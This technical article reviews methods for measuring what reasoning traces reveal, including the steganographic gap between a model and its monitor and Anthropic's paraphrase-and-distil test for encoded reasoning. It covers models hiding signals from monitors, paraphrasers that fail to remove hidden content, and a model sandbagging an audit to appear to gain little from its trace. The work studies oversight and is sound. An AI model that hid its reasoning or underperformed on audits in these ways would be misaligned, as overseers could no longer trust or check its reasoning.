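
The likelihood of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences per token compound. If a trace makes each token of a 200-token program 5% more likely than the other traces do, the whole program becomes about 17,000 times as likely and the score is practically at its maximum. The score has no corresponding lower limit. If one of the other 15 traces had that advantage instead, the score would be about −10 bits, so a few such cases can dominate an average.

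Anwar and colleagues divide the score by the number of output tokens, which avoids favoring long outputs but makes the maximum score depend on output length. With 16 traces, an output can score at most 2.77 nats in total, which is 0.28 nats per token for a 10-token answer but only 0.028 for a 100-token program. A new model that writes longer programs can therefore score lower even if its traces are as informative as the old model's.

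The scale also varies between models. On the coding task, the estimates for one DeepSeek model were almost a hundred times lower than those for the other models. A researcher comparing models should therefore report the total score and the output length as well as the score per token. A short target, such as the final answer or a yes-or-no label, avoids most of these problems.

### Several wordings of one answer

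Even a short answer can have several wordings, and a trace may change which one is most likely. Suppose that without a trace, a model gives "B" a probability of 30% and "The answer is B" 10%. With the trace, these probabilities become 20% and 70%. Scoring only "B" gives −0.58 bits, as if the trace had made the answer less likely. Adding the probabilities of both wordings gives a rise from 40% to 90%, or 1.17 bits.

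*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) defines its measure by summing the probability over all valid answers. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can fix the format and compare only the probabilities of the option letters. An open question has too many possible wordings to list, but the researcher can sample many answers, group the equivalent ones and use each group's share as its probability. With 20 samples, the smallest share above zero is 5%. An answer that never appears would have infinite log loss, so the researcher has to add a small amount to every count.

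### When log-probabilities are missing

Sampling also works for models whose developers don't release log-probabilities. The K-trace estimator is harder to replace, because the researcher has to insert each alternative trace into the model's context. The researcher can use an open model as a stand-in, but the result is then the usable information for the open model.

Accuracy is the simplest substitute, and the researcher can convert it back into bits by turning each answer into a forecast. The chosen option gets a probability equal to the decoder's accuracy on separate cases, and the other options share the rest equally. With four options, a decoder that is right 40% of the time without the trace has a loss of 1.92 bits. If it is right 70% of the time with the trace, its loss is 1.36 bits, so the trace provides 0.57 bits. This method puts different models on the same scale whatever their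 style, but it discards any difference between a confident answer and a guess.

The comparison should still be paired. Suppose that in 1,000 independent cases, the trace corrects 150 wrong answers and makes 50 right answers wrong, raising accuracy from 60% to 70%. The 95% interval for the gain is ±2.7 percentage points. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of cases would widen it to ±4.2 points.

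### Information gain at each step

Researchers can also apply the method to part of a trace to find where the information enters. Ton and colleagues fine-tune a language model, which they call a supervisor, to predict the correct answer from the reasoning up to any given step. A step's information gain is the drop in the supervisor's loss when it reads that step. If the loss starts at 2.0 bits and falls to 1.6 after the first step and 0.3 after the second, the gains are 0.4 and 1.3 bits, which add up to the whole trace's gain of 1.7 bits.

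The method needs correct answers but no labels for individual steps. Ton and colleagues assume that once a model makes a mistake on a necessary step, neither that step nor any later one adds information about the correct answer. A low gain should therefore show where the reasoning went wrong.

Two other methods judge a partial solution by its chance of ending in the right answer. One trains a classifier to predict success, and the other, Math-Shepherd, has the model finish the solution several times and counts the correct results. In one test comparing these methods with information gain, a simulated model failed at the third of five steps whenever the second step's result fell in a particular set. The classifier could predict the failure from the second step's result, so it often marked that step as wrong. Information gain classified steps correctly 96% of the time, compared with 77% for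 the classifier and 60% for Math-Shepherd.

In a more realistic test, Llama-3-8B had to calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. It got these right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time, and the information gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027. The method correctly identified the addition as the failing step, but gain doesn't measure correctness, since the second step was the most accurate and had a much lower gain than the first. The gains make sense only as usable information for a supervisor that can't do all the arithmetic itself. Ton and colleagues interpret them as mutual information, but that is zero at every step, as on GSM8K, because the problem already determines the answer.

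The results were weaker on PRM800K, a set of model-written solutions to competition math problems with human labels for each step. The average gain was 0.168 for correct steps, 0.058 for incorrect steps and −0.011 for neutral steps. Incorrect steps therefore helped the supervisor a little, contrary to the assumption. With the best threshold, information gain caught 84% of incorrect steps but also flagged 37% of correct ones. The classifier caught only 55% of incorrect steps and flagged 18% of correct ones. Information gain is accurate enough to compare kinds of steps across a dataset, but not to judge whether a single step is correct.

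If correct answers aren't available, a researcher might track the model's uncertainty instead, measured as entropy. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues show that this can mislead, because a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. In tests on 16 open-weight models, a drop in entropy did not reliably accompany a rise in the probability of the correct answer in base models, which are trained only to predict text. The link was generally stronger after further training, but could weaken on problems too hard for the model.

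For oversight, the supervisor can be the monitor and the target whether the program cheats. The gains then show how early in a trace the monitor could flag cheating.

### Repeated and combined information

Information gain depends on the order of the steps. If two steps state the same fact, the first gets all the credit, and if a decoder needs two facts together, the step that supplies the second gets the credit for both. *Partial information decomposition* is meant to separate these cases. It divides the information that two pieces of text carry about an answer into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide (redundancy), and what they provide only in combination (synergy).

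Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, apply this to each step of a trace and everything before it. They use the same arithmetic problem as Ton and colleagues. Neither 3x nor 2y is enough to find 3x + 2y, so most of the information in the first two steps is synergy. To detect repetition, they calculate

redundancy − η × (the larger of the step's unique information and the synergy)

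where η is a constant of at least 1. They classify a step as repetitive if the result is positive.

The calculation needs many examples of the same step, but a trace contains only one. Halder and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite each problem and its trace up to 50 times, changing only the numbers. A small text encoder turns the earlier steps, the current step and the answer into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text. A clustering algorithm then sorts each of the three into 10 groups. The decomposition uses only the group labels, so it misses any detail lost in the encoding or clustering. There are 1,000 possible combinations of groups, and estimating their frequencies from only about 50 examples is likely to introduce large errors.

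On a benchmark with human labels for redundant steps, the method was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a measure of information gain and 51.6% for comparing the embeddings of the steps. The number of repetitive steps in a trace correlated strongly with the trace's length, at 0.91 and 0.95 for two reasoning models on GSM8K. Part of this correlation is expected, because a longer trace has more steps that could be repetitive.

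Halder and colleagues acknowledge that the results can depend on the encoder and the clustering. They repeated the analysis of one problem with 10, 15 and 20 clusters and found that the overall pattern stayed much the same. But the verdict on an individual step can change. The table shows their figures for the fifth step, with the repetition score calculated at η = 1.25, the value they used for this problem.

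| Clusters | Redundancy | Unique to the step | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.628 | 0.382 | 0.151 |
| 15 | 0.710 | 0.462 | 0.133 |
| 20 | 0.699 | 0.565 | −0.008 |

The step counts as repetitive with 10 or 15 clusters but not with 20. Anyone using the method to judge individual steps should therefore repeat it with several cluster counts and encoders, and trust only the results that don't change.

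## Comparing what the model extracts with what a monitor extracts

A usable-information score describes what one decoder gets from a trace. To find out whether a monitor gets as much as the model does, a researcher can score both on the same traces and the same target, then subtract. In their steganography paper, Anwar and colleagues call the difference the steganographic gap:

Δ = I_model(Z→Y|X) − I_comparison(Z→Y|X)

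The comparison decoder can be the monitor or any trusted model with abilities similar to the model that wrote the trace. In the earlier four-option question, suppose decoder A wrote the trace and decoder B is the monitor. A gains 1.85 bits from the trace and B gains 0.68, so the gap is 1.17 bits.

Dividing by the model's own gain gives the normalised gap:

Δ / I_model = 1 − I_comparison / I_model

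The normalised gap for A and B is 0.63, which means B misses 63% of the usable information that A gets. The gap is 1 when the comparison decoder gains nothing and 0 when it gains as much as the model. It has no lower limit, and it is undefined when the model gains nothing.

The raw and normalised gaps can move in opposite directions. In one experiment, decoders had to recover a secret from a modified GPT-4.1's traces, which were hard for other models to read. One version's traces raised its own success rate by 86.7 percentage points and GPT-5's by 30.3, so the raw gap was about 56 points and the normalised gap was 0.65. Another version's traces raised its own success rate by only 23.5 points and didn't raise GPT-5's. The raw gap fell to 23.5 points because the traces helped the model less, while the normalised gap rose to 1 because they didn't help GPT-5 at all.

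### Watching decoders instead of inspecting the text

The usual way to detect steganography is to look for statistical differences between a suspicious text and text known to contain no hidden message. For reasoning traces this is circular, because nobody can collect clean traces without already knowing which ones are clean. Normal traces also vary a lot between models. Odd wording is an unreliable sign of a hidden message, since it can be a harmless product of training, and text that looks ordinary can still contain one.

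Anwar and colleagues instead rely on hidden information being useful to the model. If it helps the model do a task, the model should do better with the trace than a similar decoder that can't read the hidden part.

They prove that the older approach is a special case of theirs. Suppose the target is whether a text contains a hidden message, with both cases equally likely. The intended recipient can always tell, so the text raises its accuracy from 50% to 100%. The comparison decoder can do no better than an ideal statistical test, which is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between texts with and without a message. TV runs from 0, if the two kinds of text are statistically identical, to 1, if they never overlap. The normalised gap is then 1 − TV. If TV is 0.2, for example, the ideal test is right 60% of the time. Its accuracy rises by 10 percentage points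 and the recipient's by 50, so the gap is (50 − 10)/50 = 0.8.

The method works only if the researcher can give the same trace to both decoders, score their responses without letting them cause harm, and see the trace's effect during the test. Reasoning traces usually meet these conditions. A developer can paste a trace into another model's context and run any resulting code in a sandbox. But the test won't detect the effect if an agent picks up information from a trace and acts on it only weeks later.

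### How the gap behaved in controlled tests

Current models have little ability to hide their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues themselves varied how readable the traces were and checked whether the gap between what the model and the monitor extracted changed with it.

In one set of tests, the model read its original trace and the comparison decoder read an altered copy. Both were the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so they had the same abilities. On GSM8k, the gap was −1 percentage point when the copy was fully readable, 24 points when about half its words were unreadable, and 59 points when all were unreadable. The normalised gap therefore rose from about zero to 0.41 and then 1.

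In the coin-flip experiment, the researchers paired three models that differed in how they wrote their traces. The normalised gap was close to zero when a model was compared with itself and reached 0.92 for the most mismatched pair. Two other pairs had gaps of 0.29 and 0.70, even though the same number of the model's terms were unfamiliar to the comparison decoder in both. Counting unfamiliar terms therefore doesn't predict the gap, so it has to be measured for each pair.

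The result also depends on the question. In another test, the alteration made the words unreadable but left the digits unchanged, and the researchers inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some traces. On the correct answer to MMLU-Pro questions, the model gained 26.6 points and the comparison decoder gained 24.1, a normalised gap of 0.09. When the question was whether the trace mentioned being evaluated, the model gained 37.1 points and the comparison decoder gained nothing, a gap of 1, although the traces were just as hard to read. Anwar and colleagues suspect that the comparison decoder could still get the MMLU-Pro answer from the numbers and equations.

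This matters for oversight because correct answers are the easiest target to label. A small gap between model and monitor on correct answers is little evidence of whether the monitor would notice a remark about evaluation or any other warning sign in the trace.

The gap shrank when the researchers made the comparison decoder reason longer. Its reasoning also correctly explained the model's terms more often, which suggests that it had learned to read the trace and had not just become better at guessing. More computation may therefore fix a positive gap for a monitor that answers immediately.

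A more capable monitor doesn't always have a smaller gap, though. In the experiment with the modified GPT-4.1, one modified version gained 88.5 points from its own traces, while an ordinary GPT-4.1 gained 81.5 points from the same traces and GPT-5 gained only 44.5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may share patterns that make their traces easier for each other to interpret, or that GPT-5 has stricter safeguards. The secret was the input that activates a backdoor in a program, so GPT-5 might have refused to report it, in which case the gap would partly measure refusals.

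### When the two decoders start from different baselines

With accuracy as the utility, the gap can also be written as

Δ = (model's lead with the trace) − (model's lead without it)

where the lead is the model's accuracy minus the comparison decoder's. A difference in baselines therefore changes the gap just as much as a difference in how well the decoders read.

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained more from readable GSM8k traces than the 14-billion-parameter model that wrote them, because the smaller model started lower. The gap was −19 points, or −0.32 when normalised.

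A negative offset like this can hide a real loss. When about a quarter of the words were unreadable, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 75.6%. The gap was still slightly negative because the smaller model had started 17.3 points behind the larger one and finished 14.8 points behind. An auditor who looked only for positive gaps would have missed the loss.

A monitor stronger than the model causes the opposite error. Decoder C in the four-option example predicts best but gains only 0.25 bits. If A is the model and C is the monitor, the gap is 1.60 bits and the normalised gap is 0.87, as if C missed most of the information.

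The normalised gap is especially misleading when the model gains little. Anwar and colleagues had a model summarise loan applications and decide on each loan. The model and a comparison decoder then had to predict each decision from the summary and a copy of the application that omitted the applicant's nationality. Both were right 88% of the time, but the normalised gap was −1.00. The summary raised the model's accuracy by 11 points, so that gap implies it raised the comparison decoder's by about 22. The whole difference came from their accuracy without the summary, which was roughly 77% for the model and 66% for the comparison decoder.

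The denominator is only 11 points, so small errors change the normalised gap a lot. It would have been −0.75 with gains of 12 and 21 points, and −1.30 with gains of 10 and 23. The researchers conclude that the summaries conveyed the decision openly, through their tone, so any capable model could pick it up. The equal accuracies of 88% support that conclusion much better than the normalised gap of −1.00 does.

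They also asked the decoders to predict the applicant's nationality. Neither gained anything from the summary. The paper gives the normalised gap as 0.00, although the formula would divide zero by zero. A reader couldn't tell from that figure alone whether both decoders had learned a lot or nothing.

Researchers should therefore report all four accuracies alongside the gap, as in this table. The loan baselines are approximate values inferred from the gains.

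| Test | Model, without → with trace | Comparison decoder, without → with trace | Gap (points) | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k, readable | 32.3% → 91.2% | 14.8% → 92.7% | −19.1 | −0.32 |
| GSM8k, a quarter of words unreadable | 32.2% → 90.4% | 14.9% → 75.6% | −2.5 | −0.04 |
| Loan decision | 77% → 88% | 66% → 88% | −11 | −1.00 |
| MMLU-Pro, mention of evaluation, words unreadable | 50.0% → 87.1% | 50.0% → 49.2% | 37.1 | 1.00 |

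In the loan test and the first GSM8k test, the comparison decoder does as well as the model or better once it has the trace, even though these two tests look the most unusual by the gap alone.

### False alarms and blind spots

A positive gap doesn't show that a model is hiding anything. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no fact. A decoder that can set a sensible threshold is right about 69% of the time, while one that always gives the same answer is right half the time, so there is a gap of about 19 points even though the measurement contains no message. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several comparison decoders of different strengths. If the gap persists with capable ones, it is less likely to be explained by the decoders' lack of ability.

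Poor prompting or training can also make a comparison decoder look worse than it is. In a second loan experiment, one decoder was right only 48% of the time on summaries written in a different style from those it had learned from. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%. The unfamiliar style had caused about a third of the original 52-point gap.

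Underestimating the model has the opposite effect. A model that knows about the test could deliberately do badly on the audit question to appear to gain little from its trace. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than ordinary underperformance, because ignoring the trace completely would look suspicious. The model would have to do about as badly as the comparison decoder, whose identity the auditor can keep secret. This argument is weaker if the model can guess which monitors its developer is likely to use.

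Even a perfect estimate of the gap can miss hidden information. The researchers prove that the gap can be exactly zero if the hidden information is useful only in combination with a fact that the test leaves out. That fact could be something about an agent's environment, or the model's belief about whether it is being evaluated. An auditor should therefore make the test resemble deployment as closely as possible.

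They also prove that for any finite list of audit questions, a trace could hide information irrelevant to every question on the list. Adding questions can only reduce what escapes detection, so they suggest choosing questions based on specific threats.

### Anthropic's paraphrase-and-distil test

Anthropic looks for hidden reasoning with a different method, which Fabien Roger described in 2025. The company reported in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that it had used this method. According to Anwar and colleagues, no other frontier lab had publicly reported an evaluation to rule out encoded reasoning.

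The test uses traces from a model trained with reinforcement learning. A separate model paraphrases them, which should remove any hidden code but keep the reasoning. The developer then fine-tunes two copies of the base model from before reinforcement learning, one on the original traces and one on the paraphrases, and tests both on new problems. If the copy trained on the originals does better, the exact wording may have mattered. In Roger's own experiment on mathematics problems, the two copies performed similarly, which suggested that hidden reasoning played no significant role there.

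Anwar and colleagues object that both outcomes are hard to interpret. If the copies perform equally well, the traces may have contained no code, the code may have survived paraphrasing, or the base model may never have learned to use it from the examples. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code, dropped legitimate steps, or produced text that is harder to learn from. They note that Roger acknowledged that both paraphrasing and distillation could confound the result.

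They tested the paraphrasing step on loan summaries that each carried one of six known hidden signals, four in the form of the text and two in its content. Before paraphrasing, a decoder could read every signal perfectly. After paraphrasing with a prompt adapted from Roger's, the decoder was still right at least 84% of the time for five of the six. A more aggressive prompt disrupted all four signals in the form, but the two in the content survived almost intact, since a paraphraser that preserves meaning can't be expected to remove signals that are part of it.

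The aggressive prompt also damaged the summaries. A language model that compared each summary with its paraphrase flagged 16% of the paraphrases for losing or changing relevant content, compared with 3% for the milder prompt. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses. On summaries with no hidden signal, the aggressive paraphrasing lowered a decoder's accuracy on rejected applications from 67% to 59%. A developer who saw a similar drop in the full test could mistake it for evidence of a code.

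The test can still put an upper limit on a code's benefit when paraphrasing removes only part of it. If paraphrasing removes at least a fifth of the benefit, the whole benefit is at most five times the difference between the two copies, so a difference of 1 point would mean a benefit of at most 5 points. This is a reasonable way to use an imperfect paraphraser, but it depends on the assumption that at least a fifth is removed. With the milder prompt, four of the six signals lost less than that.

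Anwar and colleagues planted the signals by fine-tuning, and they concede that signals that emerge during reinforcement learning may be noisier and easier to break. Loan summaries probably also leave more room for hidden content than mathematics does. The researchers didn't run the distillation step, so they showed that a paraphraser can fail but not how often the complete test would fail.

The steganographic gap was positive for all six signals, ranging from 27 to 52 points. The comparison favors the gap somewhat, because the researchers knew what the signals were about and chose the loan decision as the audit question, whereas an auditor of a real model has to guess which question to use. Anthropic's test also has this problem, because it only measures performance on the original task and would miss a signal that helps with something else.

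The two tests also measure different things. The paraphrase test measures whether the exact wording helps a model learn the task, without involving a monitor. The gap shows how much of the model's advantage a particular monitor shares, which is closer to what an operator needs to know. A null result in the paraphrase test is weak evidence that the wording carries no code, but it doesn't show that any monitor can follow the reasoning.

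### Giving one model's trace to another

Researchers have run similar comparisons while looking for ways to make inference cheaper. If a strong model can reason once and weaker models can answer from its trace, fewer queries need the strong model. These experiments also show what one model can extract from another's ordinary traces.

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave traces from three open models to four weaker ones. They used AIME (competition mathematics with whole-number answers), MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles whose answer is a completed grid). With complete traces, the weaker models' accuracy differed from that of the stronger models by an average of only 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. On its own, the weakest model solved only 16% of the AIME problems, while the models that supplied the traces solved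 70% to 84%.

A complete trace usually states the answer, so this almost perfect result may not show that reasoning transferred. To see when the traces became useful, Cheng and colleagues cut each one into ten parts and revealed them one at a time. After each part, the weaker model either had to answer immediately or could reason further first.

On AIME, when models had to answer immediately from a partial trace, 94.5% of their first correct responses came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. When the models could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point. The partial traces had therefore given them useful information, even though it wasn't enough for an immediate answer.

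The results on the other tests were less clear. On MMLU-Pro, 64% of the first correct immediate answers came before the trace stated the answer. The weaker models already differed in accuracy before they read any of the trace, so their own knowledge probably explains much of this result. On ZebraLogic, 40% came before the full solution appeared, but models had seen an average of 83% of its components by the time they first answered correctly. With continued reasoning, that average was only 38%.

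These results limit what we can conclude from a small steganographic gap. In their standard procedure, Anwar and colleagues require both decoders to answer immediately. If a mathematics problem comes with a complete trace, both may find the stated answer there, and the gap will be near zero whether or not the monitor could follow the working. A better test of whether the monitor understands the reasoning would be to cut the trace off before the answer appears and let both decoders continue. Each decoder's baseline would then be its accuracy when it reasons from the prompt alone.

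Cheng and colleagues also looked at what in a trace helped before the answer appeared, using AIME problems that a weaker model couldn't solve without the trace. Of 494 partial traces, 48% supplied a general approach, such as a useful equation, and 47% supplied intermediate results. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked.

Even very small models can use partial traces. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B continue traces from Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. On AIME problems from 2025, the first 20% of a trace was enough to improve the small model's accuracy and let it solve problems it had previously failed. Traces from Qwen3-32B helped more, but those from GPT-OSS-20B also helped, despite their very different style.

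*CoT-X* (2025) found a similar family effect with 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. It tested all 64 pairings of eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, with one model reasoning and the other answering from a shortened trace. Transfer was most reliable within a family but still worked across families. Selecting the most important passages improved accuracy by up to 40.5% over keeping the beginning of the trace at the same length. However, the selection method favors passages near the conclusion, which the beginning of a trace often leaves out, so some of the improvement may come from preserving a stated answer.

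Together with the GPT-4.1 result, these findings suggest that a comparison decoder from the model's own family tends to make traces look easier to read than they are for other monitors. A developer who plans to use a monitor from another family should measure the gap with that monitor.

Traces can also contain information about the model that wrote them, as well as about the task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this by keeping the reader the same and changing which model's answers it had to predict. The reader, GPT-5-mini, was given a passage, a model's answer to one question about it and, in half of the conditions, a reasoning trace for that answer. It then predicted the answer to another question about the same passage. Traces from Llama-3-8B raised its accuracy by 24.0 percentage points when it predicted Llama's answers, but by an average of 18.2 points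 when it predicted those of two other models.

Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model. The difference of 5.8 points probably overstates the specific part, because GPT-5-mini's accuracy was harder to raise for the other two models in the first place. Those models' own traces raised it by 18.4 and 22.3 points, an average of 20.3, so replacing those traces with Llama's reduced the gain by only about 2 points. The answers to these questions are usually in the passage, so the models had few opportunities to behave differently. On a task where they make different choices, the model-specific part could be much larger.

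## Testing whether the model uses its trace by altering it

A usable-information score doesn't show whether the model's own output depends on its trace, so researchers test that separately by altering the trace.

Suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 pens, five of the pens are broken, and the question is how many work. The model writes "3 × 12 = 36", then "36 − 5 = 31", then "The answer is 31." The simplest test is to cut the trace after the first step and force the model to answer immediately. If it still answers 31, it didn't need to write down the second step.

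The researcher can also delete or corrupt one step, leave the rest in place and ask for the answer. If the first step becomes "3 × 12 = 38", the model can still get 31 by copying the end of the trace. To prevent this, the researcher can remove everything after the corrupted step and let the model continue from there. The model might use 38 and answer 33, point out the error, or use 36 without mentioning the error.

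Resampling measures a step's effect without editing its wording. The researcher cuts the trace just before the step and has the model finish it many times, then repeats this with a cut just after the step. If 60% of the continuations from the earlier cut and 95% of those from the later cut reach the answer 31, the step raised the chance of that answer by 35 percentage points.

### Cutting the trace short

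Most of these tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They truncated each trace after each sentence in turn, made the model answer from what remained, and checked whether that answer matched the one it gave after the full trace. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

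A trace can change answers without improving accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the model was right 42% of the time without a trace and 43% with one, yet this set ranked second, after the algebra problems, in how much the model's answers depended on the trace. The trace must have spoiled almost as many answers as it corrected.

Lanham and colleagues also had a language model insert a mistake into one sentence of the trace, then let the original model continue from there. This test ranked the eight sets in almost the same order. Replacing the trace with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, and paraphrasing it made little difference, so the benefit seemed to come from the content of the reasoning. On most tasks, larger models depended on their traces less.

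Filler text now helps some models, such as GPT-6 Astra. Traces in the 2023 study averaged four sentences, but current ones can have hundreds of steps, so researchers have moved from asking whether a model uses its trace to asking which steps matter. They have also found several ways the original tests can mislead.

### Continuing from a corrupted step

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) reports the largest recent test of this kind. Jia and Mu mainly tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, and repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They used GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), and kept the 7,691 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in at least three steps. For each question, they corrupted the step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through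 the trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

This produced 21,238 continuations. In each, the model could silently ignore the error, explicitly correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu call the last outcome error propagation.

| Dataset | Gemma's accuracy before any change | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
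| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Gemma followed the error more often on datasets that were harder for it, but the type of corruption also differed between datasets. On GSM8K, the researchers changed a number or an operator, while on the other two they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right. They therefore ran the missing combinations of difficulty and corruption type, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult counterpart to GSM8K. The table shows how often Gemma followed the error.

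| Type of corruption | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Across all 28,584 continuations, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of corruption. Their table shows that the type of corruption can matter more than this split suggests. On multistep arithmetic, changing a number misled Gemma 46 points more often than a false statement did, while the harder task increased how often false statements misled it by only 12 points. This effect is barely visible in the overall split because fewer than 2,000 of the continuations combined a changed number with a hard task.

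The best evidence that difficulty matters comes from within MMLU, where the format and the corruptions were the same for all 29 subjects. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on global facts.

The labels don't reliably separate continuations that ignore an error from those that correct it. The language model Claude Haiku sorted most of the ambiguous cases. When Jia and Mu tried four versions of its instructions on the 15,336 continuations that hadn't followed the error, the share classed as ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labeled 500 continuations agreed 97.4% of the time, but their consensus matched the published three-way labels only 76% of the time. In most of the mismatches, the published label was a correction, but both people judged that the continuation ignored the error.

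Judging whether the model followed the error is much easier. The two people agreed in every case, and their consensus matched the published labels 96% of the time. The exception was BIG-Bench Hard, where the automatic scoring sometimes marked right answers as wrong. In a random sample from that dataset, people found that Gemma had followed the error 24% of the time, compared with 44% in the published labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K. The datasets therefore stay in the same order, but the 40.9% is probably too high.

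Llama followed errors more often than Gemma on all three datasets (12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%), as you would expect from a weaker model. DeepSeek's rates were much lower, at 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. But Jia and Mu corrupted the steps DeepSeek writes after it finishes thinking, not the thinking itself, so these figures are weak evidence about whether the model depends on its reasoning trace.

The GSM8K result doesn't support Jia and Mu's description of traces on easy tasks as decorative. After the cut, the model could still write more steps and use them to redo the corrupted one. Without any trace, a model can fail most GSM8K problems, as the steganography experiments showed. Gemma's 94.5% shows that one wrong step rarely misleads it, but doesn't show that it could solve the problems without writing any steps.

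Gemma followed 33.5% of early errors and only 22.5% of late ones, even though early errors leave more room to recover. This is partly because more steps can build on an early error. The model followed the error about 20% of the time when one or two steps were left, and 41% of the time when nine or more were left.

### Reading a finished trace

Leaving the end of the trace in place creates a different problem. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models complete worked solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted the first, middle or last third. Corrupting the last third reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 97% to 21%, while corrupting either of the other thirds had no effect. A researcher might conclude that the important computation happens at the end.

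But the solutions ended with a sentence such as "The answer is 24." When Garcia removed only that sentence, corrupting the last third of each solution lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76, so the original test had mostly measured where the answer was written.

Garcia then kept the working correct and changed only the final answer. The table shows what the models did with these contradictory solutions.

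| Model | Gave the correct answer | Copied the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 94% | 1% |

Conversely, when the working was corrupted but the final line was correct, Qwen 2.5-3B was right 95% of the time. The answer's position also mattered. In a separate run, Qwen 2.5-7B copied a wrong answer 59% of the time when that answer came last, but only 2% of the time when it was in a header above the question. The effect almost disappeared in the 32-billion-parameter model, but that result comes from one model on 100 problems, and Garcia tested nothing larger.

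These results don't show that the models already had their answers before reasoning. The models mostly copied the last line when they read a finished solution, but they built up the answer step by step when they wrote their own. Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write solutions to 200 problems, stopped it after each step and forced an answer. It was right 1.5% of the time from the question alone, 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. The 7-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern.

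A test that corrupts a finished trace can't show which steps the model needed while writing it. As controls, Garcia recommends measuring accuracy from the question alone, recording where the trace states the answer, and corrupting the beginning, middle and end separately. Researchers should also repeat the test with the answer line removed.

The sentence that replaces that line needs checking too. Garcia first used one that included "Let me verify this computation", and Qwen 2.5-7B gave its answer with the wrong sign in 94 of 100 cases. A more neutral sentence fixed most of the sign errors, but the model's accuracy with an uncorrupted trace was still only 27%, compared with 61% with the original answer line.

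Editing a step can make the model seem to depend on it more than it does, even when no later text states the answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares editing with activation patching, which changes the model's internal state but not the text. The tasks were chains of two to six lookups among invented words, such as finding the r of X and then the s of the result. The researchers knew in advance which final answer should follow if one lookup had a different result.

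When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the written result and let Qwen3-4B continue, it reached the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. When they left the text alone and patched in that step's activations from a run with a different result, it did so 76.9% of the time. The gap was 20 points on two-step chains and under 7 on six-step ones. They conclude that behavioral scores are upper bounds. However, some of the gap probably comes from patches that didn't take full effect, since even patching the underlying fact in the prompt changed the answer as predicted only 83% of the time.

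### Scoring individual steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, give each step a True-Thinking Score. They make small random changes to the numbers in the step, add the words "The final result is" immediately after it, and measure the probability, p, that the model gives to the answer it reached after its full trace. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is

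½ × (|p(original step) − p(altered step)| with earlier steps intact + |p(original step) − p(altered step)| with earlier steps altered)

Suppose altering a step lowers p from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.55 to 0.15 when they aren't. The score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.40), or about 0.2. The step would seem hardly to matter if we measured only the first drop, but the second shows that the model can use the step when the earlier ones are unreliable.

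Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. A few steps have most of the effect. On AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps from one small DeepSeek model scored above 0.3.

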